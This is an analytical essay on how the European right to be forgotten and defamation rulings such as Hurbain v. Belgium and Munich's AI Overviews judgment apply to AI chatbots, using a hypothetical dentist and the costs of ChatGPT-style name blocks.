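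### Replacing a name with an X

In 2023 the Strasbourg court upheld an order to alter lawful journalism in a news archive for the first time. The case concerned an article of about twenty lines on a series of fatal road accidents, which the Belgian daily *Le Soir* printed in November 1994. The article named G., a doctor who had been drinking when he caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. He received a suspended two-year sentence in 2000, and his formal rehabilitation in 2006 cleared his criminal record.

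*Le Soir* put its archive online in 2008, and the article became the first Google result for G.'s name. He feared losing his job or his patients. The newspaper refused to change the text but asked Google three times to delist the article, and said it got no reply. The Belgian courts then ordered the newspaper to replace G.'s name with the letter X.

In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, upheld the order by twelve votes to five. The judges set out seven criteria for requests to alter an online news archive. The table shows what they accepted about G. and how the same criteria might apply to Dr M.

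| Criterion | G. and the 1994 crash | Dr M. and the 2012 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | Criminal, but not so grave that time made no difference | Professional misconduct |
| Time elapsed | Sixteen years before his first request | Fourteen years |
| Current interest | Statistical value for the road safety debate | She still bills patients |
| Public profile and later conduct | Unknown to the public; avoided the media | Not a public figure; no repeat |
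| Harm from continued availability | A "virtual criminal record" open to patients and colleagues | She would need evidence of serious harm |
| Accessibility | Free to read and easy to find by name | Online |
| Effect on press freedom | Loss of one name from the online text | The same, but patients need the name |

For Dr M., the last row probably matters most. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, distinguished the public's interest in an article from its interest in a person's identity. Readers can learn about drunk driving from the 1994 article without knowing who G. was, but a report of billing fraud that withheld the dentist's name would be useless to a patient choosing a dentist.

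The judges treated privacy and expression as equally valuable rights but gave some of the seven criteria more weight than others. They held that archives should, as a general rule, remain "authentic, reliable and complete". Someone who wants an archive changed must therefore substantiate serious harm, which someone asking a search engine to delist a page doesn't have to do. National courts must also choose the remedy that suits the person's aim and restricts the press least.

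That last rule is hard to reconcile with the result. G. mostly objected to the article appearing in searches for his name, and de-indexing might have solved this without changing the article's text. He had proposed it as a fallback. The Belgian courts never examined it, and the majority excused them because Belgian civil courts rule only on what the parties request. *Le Soir* had also opposed noindex tags, saying they could cause problems on its website.

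Judge Ranzoni, writing for the five dissenters, thought a court asked to alter a lawful article should require a pressing social need and strict proportionality, rather than balance two equal rights as the majority had. He thought the court should look to search engines first and permit changes to the text only as a last resort. He found no real evidence of serious harm to G., since the article had been online for two years before G. complained. He also gave no weight to the surviving print copy, because many newspapers now publish only online.

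Commentators divided along similar lines. Ní Chinnéide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, considers the outcome a fair balance. Media Defence, in *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium*, calls it an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten. The dissent has the better method, because a lighter remedy was available and nobody tested it. But *Le Soir* was in a poor position to object, because it had resisted that remedy. The ruling requires newspapers to consider only specific requests that come with evidence of serious harm, not to anonymise their archives in general.

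### Could an AI company claim the same protection?

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must create exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression, which can include exemptions from the right to erasure. An explanatory recital specifically mentions "news archives and press libraries". Each state writes its own exemptions, so Dr M.'s rights against the newspaper depend partly on where the newspaper is based.

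An AI company could argue that the exemption for journalism covers it too. The CJEU has interpreted journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, whoever does it. In 2019 it accepted that a man who posted a video of police officers on YouTube might be covered. The GDPR also dropped the word "solely" from the earlier directive, which had exempted only processing done solely for journalistic purposes.

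A general chatbot's claim to the journalism exemption in Article 85 still looks weak. The CJEU said in the YouTube case that publishing personal data online isn't automatically journalism, and in *Google Spain* it doubted that a search engine would qualify. When a chatbot tells one user about Dr M.'s suspension, no editor has decided that the public should know about it. A newspaper that ran a chatbot on its own archive would have a better claim. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as publication is a separate dispute. An AI company that can't rely on Article 85 can still invoke the general exception for freedom of expression in Article 17(3), but it must then justify keeping the information in the particular case.

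Article 89 allows EU or national law to relax certain rights, including the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. In return, it requires safeguards, and anyone who can achieve their purpose without identifying people must do so.

Under the GDPR's recitals, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company might rely on Article 89 while studying an experimental model. Answering the public's questions about dentists is a different purpose, and the research provisions do not clearly cover it. The archiving provisions are even less likely to apply, because the recitals refer to bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting value, and AI companies have no such duty. A model's weights also make a poor archive by the Strasbourg court's standard, since they don't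 keep the newspaper's report as a document that someone could consult, and the model may reproduce it wrongly or mix it with another.

### What historians lose and what people gain

In 2013 the Association of French Archivists petitioned against the draft GDPR, fearing that it would make institutions destroy or anonymise records once they had served their original purpose. Archivists mainly argue that nobody can tell in advance which records will matter. Sixteen organisations, led by the free speech group ARTICLE 19, made the same point to the judges in *Hurbain*. An unknown person may later run for office, and an old report may help explain a new event. If several of Dr M.'s patients found false invoices next year, a journalist would want to know about 2012.

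The media outlets in the German brothers' case added that digital archives had become virtually the only source for research into contemporary history. They had an interest in the outcome, but it is true that many newspapers no longer print a copy that a library could keep.

But the paper archives that historians defend never exposed people as searchable archives do. Before 2008, someone who wanted to read about G.'s crash had to know roughly when it happened and find the right issue. Once the newspaper digitised its archive, his patients could find the same twenty lines with a search, which undermined the state's decision that he had been punished enough. The European Court of Human Rights noted that society, too, has an interest in letting people reintegrate after serving a sentence. An archive can also mislead by omission, for example when it holds a report of an arrest but not of the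 acquittal.

Much of this conflict disappears if researchers can consult a complete copy while the public version omits a name, but this is harder to arrange than it sounds. The Belgian appeal court thought *Le Soir* could keep the original digital version intact, but the newspaper's lawyer told the European Court of Human Rights that the paper had also anonymised its internal master archive. By then the online archive was also behind a paywall. Judge Krenc observed that an archive's integrity means little if historians and the public can't access it.

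### Newsrooms that review old stories

Outside Europe, courts are less willing to order such changes. Media Defence's *Right To Be Forgotten* reports that in 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court held a general right to be forgotten incompatible with the constitution. In the United States, the First Amendment makes courts very unlikely to order changes to an accurate, lawful report, though some newsrooms make changes voluntarily.

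Cleveland.com began considering requests in 2018 to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. *The Boston Globe* started a similar programme called Fresh Start in 2021, in which a committee of journalists can update a story, remove a name or keep the page out of Google's results. The committee applies a stricter standard to requests involving public figures or serious crimes. The same year, to keep such names out of its stories from the start, the Associated Press, a news agency, stopped naming suspects in brief reports of minor crimes that it didn't expect to follow up.

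By 2012, Belgian publishers had settled on the milder approach of correcting inaccurate articles and adding later developments to incomplete ones. The article about G. was neither inaccurate nor incomplete, and the Belgian appeal court thought a note about his rehabilitation would only have prolonged the stigma. When someone is later acquitted, a note may be the best remedy, since readers learn of the acquittal and the original text survives.

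Newsroom review has an advantage over a lawsuit because editors can check their own notes and phone the people involved. It also costs the requester little. But editors are judging their own work, and they differ in what they will change. An AI company that followed each newsroom's decision would treat two people with identical histories differently, depending on which paper had covered them.

### The proposed right to be remembered

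The dissenters in *Hurbain* wrote of a "right to remember" that the press exercises for everyone. Judge Krenc doubted that a publisher could hold a personal right to remember on behalf of a whole community. *The Right to Be Remembered* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy, 2025) applies the idea to AI models. It argues that a chatbot merges many sources into one authoritative-sounding answer, so that people with a small digital presence gradually vanish. It calls on developers to preserve contributions, show where information came from and admit uncertainty, and concludes that collective memory in foundational models must take precedence over individual claims to erasure.

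Their worry about omissions is reasonable. A list of search results at least shows that several sources exist, while readers of a fluent answer can't tell what is missing. But most of their evidence concerns neglect rather than removal requests. For example, they cite an analysis of 496,665 biomedical articles, only about 40% of which had a DOI, the permanent identifier that helps people locate a paper. This shows that some scientists' work is harder to trace, but it doesn't help decide whether a chatbot should mention a dentist's suspension. A forgotten scientist's claim to more attention can't justify overriding Dr M.'s claim to less.

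Zhavoronkov and colleagues also describe models as "vaults of human history", although they acknowledge that models don't store discrete facts. They accept that privacy matters, and say in their closing discussion that remembrance should not mean perpetuating all data. But they offer no test for deciding which data to forget and no procedure for hearing the person concerned. Their rule that collective memory "generally outweighs" privacy would decide nearly every contested request in advance, even when the public has almost no use for the information.

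### When readers seldom open the archive

The European rulings assume that people consult the archive themselves. In *Hurbain*, the judges noted that an old article is unlikely to attract anyone who isn't looking for it, because consulting an archive takes an active search. A chatbot weakens that assumption, because someone who asks about Dr M.'s opening hours may also learn what happened in 2012.

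The change in habits was measurable by 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for that year found that 7% of people across 48 markets, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. The Pew Research Center studied Google searches by American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source inside it in only 1% of visits. People who saw summaries may have been asking simpler questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Neither study looked at how people check a dentist's background, and both are old by the standards of AI.

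If most patients read only the chatbot's answer, Dr M. suffers more from a chatbot that volunteers the story than from a page that few people open. Her patients also lose more when the chatbot withholds the story, because they are less likely to find the report themselves. A company can't fully answer their objection by pointing out that the newspaper's archive is intact, and the archive may not stay that way. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the median web address stops working after about a decade, and the free speech groups in *Hurbain* gave Biancardi's newspaper as an example of legal costs forcing an outlet to close.

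The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Right to be forgotten* (2026), a summary of a factsheet prepared with the Strasbourg court's registry, separates cases in which the press republishes old judicial information from cases about articles that remain online. A chatbot composes a new sentence about an old event each time someone asks, so its answer resembles both kinds of publication.

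The courts' middle remedies don't work as well for such a system. Even if a search for Dr M.'s name no longer returned the newspaper's report, a chatbot could find the report by searching for its subject and use it to answer a question about her. And if the newspaper replaced her name with an X, a model trained on the earlier version might still supply the name.

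## Is a chatbot treated like a search engine or like a publisher?

Like a search engine, a chatbot finds material that other people wrote, but the user reads sentences that appear nowhere else. MediaLaws' *The Munich Ruling on Google AI Overviews* asks whether Google, by offering such answers, has turned from a neutral messenger into an author. The answer matters because the courts have made different rules for search engines and publishers.

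| | Search engine | News publisher |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can demand | Delisting from searches for their name | At most a correction, de-indexing or removal of the name, the last only with evidence of serious harm |
| Must the company act before a complaint? | Usually not | Yes, it answers for its own words from the start |
| Weight of readers' access | Real, but as a rule less than the person's rights | High, and archives should normally stay complete |

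An AI company would benefit most from having both a search engine's freedom to wait for complaints and a publisher's strong protection for what it says. The first German court to hold Google liable for its AI summaries came close to the reverse, giving the company a publisher's responsibility from the start and a search engine's weaker protection.

### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary shown with the ordinary results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview began with "Yes", stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. It also connected the publisher and a subsidiary with companies they had nothing to do with. It cited a law firm's article that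 mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced much the same text. Later overviews were better and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

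On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted a preliminary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did so even though the text had improved, because the judges could not rule out that the old claims would reappear. They refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because it was not especially damaging and the publisher had not shown it to be untrue.

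The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it summarised the search results in new words and under headings that none of the sources used. "Above all", they wrote, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result.

These reasons could lead to different results for Dr M. The local newspaper did report her suspension, so a chatbot that repeats the report invents nothing. If rewording is enough to make an answer the company's own, the company is responsible for its sentence about her, but if the Munich ruling depended on the invented connection, a faithful summary might still count as the newspaper's content. The Munich case involved both rewording and an invented connection, so the judges did not have to decide whether rewording alone was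 enough.

### Why Google lost a search engine's privileges

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine must act only when someone specifically notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. A search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists. A general duty to check those pages could make search, and therefore most use of the internet, impossible.

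The Munich judges found that this reasoning did not fit AI Overviews. Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and people can use the internet without overviews because ordinary results already let them find things. Google had also cited an older ruling that limited its responsibility for autocomplete in a similar way. The judges replied that autocomplete only suggests questions, whereas an overview answers them.

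They also worried that the publisher might have nobody to sue if Google could refuse to act on anything short of an obvious violation. The publisher could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made. This argument is sound for invented claims, but it does little to help Dr M., who can take her complaint to the newspaper.

Google argued that users know they should check the links. The judges compared users who don't to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A headline that makes sense alone is a statement, they reasoned, regardless of what the article inside adds. They also observed that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to verify every link.

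The judges left open whether Google must act before anyone complains. They said one might consider a duty to check that begins only with a complaint, but the publisher had complained by email and through the form, so the question did not affect the outcome. They did decide that such a duty should cover more than obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the finding about authorship. That is probably right, because a company that must investigate every substantiated complaint needs people or systems to do so, whether or not it counts as the author.

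### A publisher's duties without a publisher's protection

The judges gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. They accepted that Google could invoke it, but said that an AI-generated opinion is the result of an algorithm and expresses nobody's conviction. They also saw the feature as mainly a commercial activity. They did not separately weigh what readers gain from such answers. That omission hardly mattered here because the answers were false, but it would matter a great deal if an answer were true.

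The burden of proof also shifted. Someone who asks a search engine to delist a page for being false must show that the page is manifestly inaccurate. In Munich, Google had to prove that the more damaging factual claims in its overview were true, and it could not do so by citing anonymous customer reviews.

The judgment helps Dr M. less than it seems to, because it restates the German rule that people must generally tolerate true factual claims, even harmful ones, and the claim about her is true. The GDPR is her better option because it allows her to object to accurate information. The Munich judges did not apply the GDPR because it protects only natural persons and both claimants were companies. The judgment therefore doesn't settle how a court would weigh an erasure request against an AI answer.

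### Appeal and later rulings

Google announced an appeal on 12 June and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood in the case ordinary but the court's theory of liability very unusual, so a higher court may well examine that theory closely.

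One other court has already followed the Munich judgment. In September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court granted an injunction to a doctor after Google's AI Mode, a section of Google Search that writes longer answers, attributed another man's criminal conviction to him. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, notes that the newspaper articles it linked to did not name the doctor. Google refused to act after two notices. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the judges relied expressly on the Munich judgment and thought Google could easily have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. The judges based their reasoning partly on the two notices, so this decision also leaves open what a company must do before it receives a complaint.

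A Berlin court had reached a different conclusion on 1 June, in a case where a claimant brought trademark and unfair competition claims over Google's AI answers about "Duftzwillinge", perfumes that smell like better-known ones. According to Grünecker, the judges declined to treat the summaries as Google's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand that they come from other websites. This only partly conflicts with the Munich ruling, because the Berlin judges were deciding whether Google was promoting goods, and the Munich judges were deciding whether it had made untrue claims about a company. But the two courts did disagree about what an ordinary user takes an AI summary to be.

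Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that attributing every answer to the provider would encourage it to block too much. That risk is real in contested cases. Dr M. can sue if the company refuses her request, but a patient who never learns of the suspension won't know to complain. A company that fears being treated as the author can easily reduce its legal exposure by granting the request.

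### The EU ruling of 16 June 2026

Less than three weeks after the Munich judgment, the CJEU issued a ruling that some commentators immediately connected with it. London Freelance Branch, a branch of a journalists' union, added the ruling as an update to its article on the Munich case, *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*.

The ruling, *WebGroup Czech Republic* and *Coyote System* (Joined Cases C-188/24 and C-190/24), arose from two disputes unrelated to AI. Two Czech companies challenged a French requirement that pornographic websites verify their users' ages, and a French company challenged a ban on alerting drivers to certain roadside checks. *Information society services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that France may impose such measures on companies based in other member states if it meets certain conditions. Except in urgent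 cases, it must first ask the company's home state to act and notify that state and the European Commission.

Commentators were interested in the part about hosts, which are companies that store material for their users. EU law generally exempts a host from liability for this material until the host learns that it is illegal. The judges held that a company loses the exemption if it controls the information, and that it has control when its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information reaches other people. They repeated the point a month later in a dispute over gambling videos on YouTube. Under that ruling, the exemption requires a "strictly technical, automated and passive activity", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026).

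If ranking users' posts already amounts to control, a company whose model rewrites web pages into new sentences can hardly claim to be a passive host. The hosting defence never fitted this case well, because it covers material that a company stores at a user's request, and the local newspaper did not ask the AI company to store anything. The June ruling removes a possible defence, but it does not make the company liable or give Dr M. a new claim. She would still need a right that the answer infringes.

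Some criticism of the ruling applies to online platforms generally, not just chatbots. *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* warns that platforms could lose their exemption from liability merely because of how they organise users' content, with serious consequences for freedom of expression. The EU's exemption exists partly to discourage companies from removing lawful material as a precaution.

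### How the draft guidelines borrow from search

Data protection regulators are moving toward treating chatbots like search engines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in draft for public consultation on 7 July, cover private companies that collect web pages to train models. These companies will inevitably collect some sensitive data, such as health data, that the GDPR largely forbids them to process. *GC and Others* had eased the same problem for search engines by applying the prohibition only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

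The draft allows a model's developer to rely on that reasoning if it can show that it meets four conditions:

- **The activity resembles that of a search engine in relevant respects.** The EDPB does not say that training always does, and leaves this to a case-by-case analysis.
- **The company collected the sensitive data only incidentally.** A developer that scraped a patients' forum in order to build a medical chatbot would presumably fail here.
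- **It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how far, the material includes such data, and so to keep them out.** A company that scrapes a few known websites would find this harder to argue than one that crawls much of the web.
- **The company takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to stop the data from spreading.** Most of the practical duties come under this heading.

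Those duties apply throughout a model's life. Before collecting data, the developer should set precise criteria for what to collect and exclude sites that typically contain sensitive data. After collection, it should delete sensitive data from its datasets as soon as it identifies them, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that they are there. While building the model, it should test how well the model resists attempts to extract the data, and add output filters. Once the chatbot is in use, the company running it should constantly monitor the answers and block any sensitive data that still appear. The EDPB adds that the company should consider unlearning in the longer term.

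Dr M.'s billing fraud is not sensitive data in this sense. But if the licensing board had suspended her for an addiction, the reports would contain health data, and the developer would have to delete them from its datasets at her request.

Under *GC and Others*, a search engine's duty begins when someone asks for a delisting, whereas the draft requires a developer to take precautions before collecting any pages. So, at least for sensitive data, the provisional answer to the question the Munich judges left open is that an AI company cannot simply wait for complaints.

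The draft also gives less weight to readers' interests. A search engine can keep some links to sensitive pages under a "strictly necessary" test, but the draft has no equivalent test for a chatbot's answers. Its filters don't apply where the GDPR permits the processing on other grounds, for example because a politician has made their own opinions public. But if a newspaper revealed that a dentist treated patients while drunk because of an addiction, the filters would withhold the addiction unless the company found another exception, even though patients have an obvious reason to know about it. This may be an oversight that the final version will correct. If it isn't corrected, a chatbot will have to withhold information that a search engine may show.

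### Can a filter stand in for a delisting?

Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects to the analogy with search engines. It argues that the CJEU could be flexible with search engines because they can always undo the harm to a particular person by delisting a page, and anyone can check that they have done so. Nobody can yet do the same for one person's data in a trained model, as the EDPB concedes. Output filters leave the data in the weights, so counting them in the company's favour rewards effort rather than any real reduction in the interference with the person's rights.

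Delisting changes what appears when someone searches for Dr M.'s name, but it does not delete anything. A filter on a chatbot's answers also leaves the stored information in place and hides it from people who ask about her. If hiding information was enough for a search engine, it is hard to see why it should never be enough for an AI company.

The objection is stronger on reliability. Dr M. can check whether a delisted address still appears in the results for a name, but a chatbot can express the same fact in many different ways. LG Berlin II (2026), the court in the perfume case, noted that Google's AI writes a new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. Even if the fact is missing from every answer Dr M. checks, it could still appear when a patient asks.

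A filter also works only where somebody runs it. Google controls every copy of its index, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what other people do with them. The comparison with delisting is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that a single company runs on its own servers, as long as the company keeps testing the filter, but it mostly fails for downloadable weights.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

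Privacy World assumes that the weights contain personal data for a filter to hide. Hamburg's data protection authority denied this in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that weights hold only relationships between tokens, so a model contains no record about any individual that one could look up or erase. The authority did not think the occasional extraction of memorised text changed this. In its view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The training must still be lawful, but in the authority's view unlawful training does not by itself make using the finished model unlawful.

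The EDPB disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training material directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must therefore examine each model individually, and a developer can't declare all language models anonymous just because of how they work.

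Later developments mostly favour the EDPB's position. Its 2026 draft refers to deleting personal data "from a model" and treats memorisation as a privacy risk, which would make little sense if weights could never contain such data. In a 2025 copyright dispute over song lyrics, judges in Munich accepted that a model's parameters can contain texts it has memorised. Copyright and data protection involve different legal questions, but Hamburg's argument was about how models store text, which is the same in both.

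The EDPB's test also seems more sensible. A compressed list of patients contains no readable sentences either, but nobody would call it anonymous. The patients care about whether someone can recover their names, and anyone who decompresses the file can.

Awkwardly, the test's answer may differ from person to person. A model trained on thousands of articles about Costeja will connect him with his old debts, so he would have data in the weights to erase, while Dr M. might have none.

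Dr M. can ask for a filter on a chatbot's answers whether or not the model's weights contain her personal data. That dispute matters more when another firm downloads the weights. If they contain her data, the firm is itself processing personal data and may have its own duties to her. If they don't, she can only complain about each chatbot that repeats the story.

### Does a delisting bind a chatbot that searches the web?

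Suppose Google has delisted the newspaper's reports for searches on Dr M.'s name, and a patient asks a chatbot, "Can I trust Dr M. with my bill?" Chatbots that search the web usually write their own queries, often several, instead of passing on the question word for word. A query with her name would miss the delisted reports, but a query such as "dentist billing fraud" plus the town's name would find them, and the model could then tell the patient about the events of 2012.

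No European court appears to have decided whether this respects the delisting. On a literal reading it does, because the EDPB describes the search engine's duty in *GC and Others* as attached to results "following a search on the basis of an individual's name", and the query that found the report did not contain a name.

But the patient still typed a name and received a profile of that person, which is the harm the CJEU identified in *Google Spain*, except that the profile now comes as a sentence instead of a list of links. If the wording of the hidden query decided the matter, a company could get around any delisting by having its model rephrase the question. It makes more sense to look at whom the user asked about and what the answer contains. The Munich Regional Court I did something similar when it held that its order could identify the banned statements without specifying the search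 query that produced them, although it was applying German personality law, not delisting rules.

Even so, a delisting binds only the search engine that granted it. If the chatbot belongs to Google, the company knows which pages it has delisted for which names, and it has no good reason to let the chatbot undo those delistings. A different AI company is a controller in its own right, but it has received no request and may not know about the delisting, so Dr M. has to write to it separately.

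Search engines could in principle share their delistings with AI companies, but that would mean circulating a list of people's names alongside the pages they most want hidden. An AI company that buys its results from a search engine may get some of the protection of delisting without the list, since the results for a query containing Dr M.'s name could omit the delisted pages. That protection doesn't apply when the model's query leaves out her name.

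A rule about names is also hard to apply in conversation. A user may ask which dentists in the town have ever been disciplined. Delisting has never prevented that kind of search, and a chatbot that followed the same logic could name Dr M. in reply. If the user then asks "Is she still practising?", the question is about Dr M. but doesn't contain her name. An AI agent may also search for her name when the user hasn't mentioned it, for example when asked to compare ten local dentists and book an appointment with the best one. The delisted reports do not appear in that search, so the agent books the appointment using an incomplete record, with no sign to the agent or the user that anything is missing.

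## What else is lost when a company blocks or unlearns a person's information?

If a chatbot stops mentioning Dr M.'s suspension, patients can no longer learn about it from the chatbot, and a balancing test can weigh that loss against her privacy. But the tools for hiding the suspension are imprecise and may also hide her opening hours, another dentist who shares her name, or some of the model's information about the licensing board. Search engines hardly have this problem, because delisting one page for one name doesn't affect other pages or searches for other names.

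OpenAI described its tools to four Canadian privacy regulators, who published their findings in May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The regulators tested only the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so most of what is known about the newer tools comes from OpenAI. The public had already seen one of the older tools go wrong.

### When ChatGPT stopped at "David Mayer"

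At the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name David Mayer. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, if the name appeared in a message at any point in a conversation, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The same thing happened when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests that OpenAI was checking ChatGPT's answers as well as users' messages.

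Five other names had the same effect: Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, both American law professors; David Faber, a television news anchor; Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert; and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about false statements.

OpenAI unblocked the name "David Mayer" within days. It said a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, as Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports, but it declined to discuss the circumstances. Nobody outside the company knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, or whether anyone had made a request. Some users suspected that an heir to the Rothschild banking family was involved, and conspiracy theories spread quickly.

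Another candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, so the historian had travel plans thwarted, payments frozen and academic correspondence blocked. Like ChatGPT's filter, the systems that blocked him matched a name without checking whom it belonged to.

The other five names still produced errors after the fix, and OpenAI did not explain why, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. Turley had written publicly about ChatGPT's false accusation against him, but he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. He later complained that ChatGPT had falsely named academics and then "effectively erased" them. Scorza had posted advice on using the GDPR to delete one's data from ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The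 Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI answered his own deletion request by blocking his name. That is plausible, but OpenAI never confirmed it.

The block also affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed his display name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, after which the chatbot would not acknowledge it. Anyone actually named David Mayer would presumably have had the same trouble. ChatGPT gave a better answer after the fix. When Entrepreneur asked about David Mayer, it replied that the name was "relatively common" and asked which one Entrepreneur meant.

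Blocking the names did not remove anyone's information from the model. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, notes that the errors occurred only in the consumer ChatGPT apps and not in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products.

### What a name block costs

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that before blocking information, it verifies that the information belongs to the person asking and checks whether the model produces it. If it decides to act, it adds the information to a blocklist. The company said it then uses one filter to look for the listed information in users' prompts and another to look for it in ChatGPT's answers.

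The listed item can be something other than a name, such as a phone number. A phone number usually belongs to one person or household, so blocking it harms almost nobody else. But no unique string of characters identifies Dr M.'s suspension. A filter that simply matches text can reliably catch the story only by blocking her name, which also blocks everything else people say or ask about anyone with that name.

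To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions that contain Dr M.'s name, and 50 of the answers would mention the suspension. A name block stops all 10,000 answers. A targeted block, which looks for mentions of the suspension, might stop 45 of those 50 and wrongly stop about 50 of the other 9,950.

| | No block | Name block | Targeted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about the suspension stopped | 0 | 50 | 45 |
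| Answers about the suspension that get through | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Other answers lost | 0 | 9,950 | About 50 |

The name block stops 199 answers about other things for each answer it stops about the suspension. Compared with the targeted block, it stops five more answers about the suspension and about 9,900 more about other things, or 1,980 for each of the five.

The 9,950 include patients who want Dr M.'s opening hours and a colleague who pastes in a conference programme and asks for a summary. If she shares her name with a novelist, most of the lost answers may be about novels. The bookkeeper who reported the false invoices could no longer get help writing about her own experience unless she left out her former employer's name.

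The table also counts every stopped answer about the suspension as a gain, which is right only if Dr M. should win the balancing test. If she should lose, the 45 or 50 stopped answers are a further loss, and they are probably the ones patients needed most.

OpenAI partly protects namesakes by taking shared names into account and acting only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the requester. This protects the novelist but leaves Dr M. without help. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its fellow regulators criticised this gap because OpenAI often cannot verify the link. As a result, a person with a common name may get no help, while a block for someone whose name is rare can be granted with little harm to others.

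Techdirt calls hard-coded name blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but says they are neither sustainable nor sensible. It would instead hold users responsible for publishing a chatbot's output without checking it. That might work for invented accusations, but it wouldn't help Dr M., because a user who checked her story would find it was true. Techdirt is surely right, though, that name blocks are unsustainable at scale. Google has received more than 1.7 million delisting requests, and a blocklist anywhere near that long would include many common names.

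### Blocking a single detail

A targeted block avoids most of this damage. OpenAI told the regulators that it can now block specific details about a public figure while letting other accurate details through. It described using this tool when the public has an interest in the person, but the person's own interests outweigh that interest for a particular detail.

If OpenAI reserves the more precise tool for public figures, a small-town dentist gets the cruder name block. This makes some sense, since fewer people need information about her than about a senator. But her namesakes lose as much from a name block as a senator's would.

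Targeted blocks are harder to build because they have to recognise a fact however it is worded. "Suspended for billing fraud", "lost her licence over false invoices" and "had some trouble with the board in 2012" all reveal the same episode, so the filter has to classify each answer and will sometimes misclassify one. Even a small error rate matters when few people ask about the fact. In the example, the filter wrongly blocks answers to only one in 200 harmless questions, yet more than half of the 95 answers it blocks have nothing to do with the suspension.

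The general relationship is simple. If $p$ is the share of questions that would draw out the fact, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly stops, then

$$\frac{\text{other answers lost}}{\text{contested answers stopped}} = \frac{f(1-p)}{rp}.$$

With the figures above, the filter blocks about 1.1 harmless answers for each one it rightly stops. If only 5 of the 10,000 questions would have led the model to mention the suspension, that number would rise to about 11. A targeted block is therefore least efficient for facts that few people ask about.

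The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. A filter for Dr M. and billing fraud will rarely block a question about her opening hours, but it may well block one about a namesake who audits dental invoices. It may also block questions about the bookkeeper's part in the case.

Users can at least see a name block. The error message in December 2024 was baffling, but people could tell from it that something was missing. With a targeted block, a patient who asks about Dr M.'s career may get a fluent biography with no sign that anything from 2012 is missing. If the patient asks whether a board has ever disciplined her and the chatbot mentions only her good standing today, the answer creates a false impression as well as withholding a fact.

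A company that blocks a detail also has to keep a record of it. The filter needs some description of Dr M.'s suspension to recognise the story about her, so the company ends up with a file of the facts that people most wanted it to forget.

### Training the model to refuse

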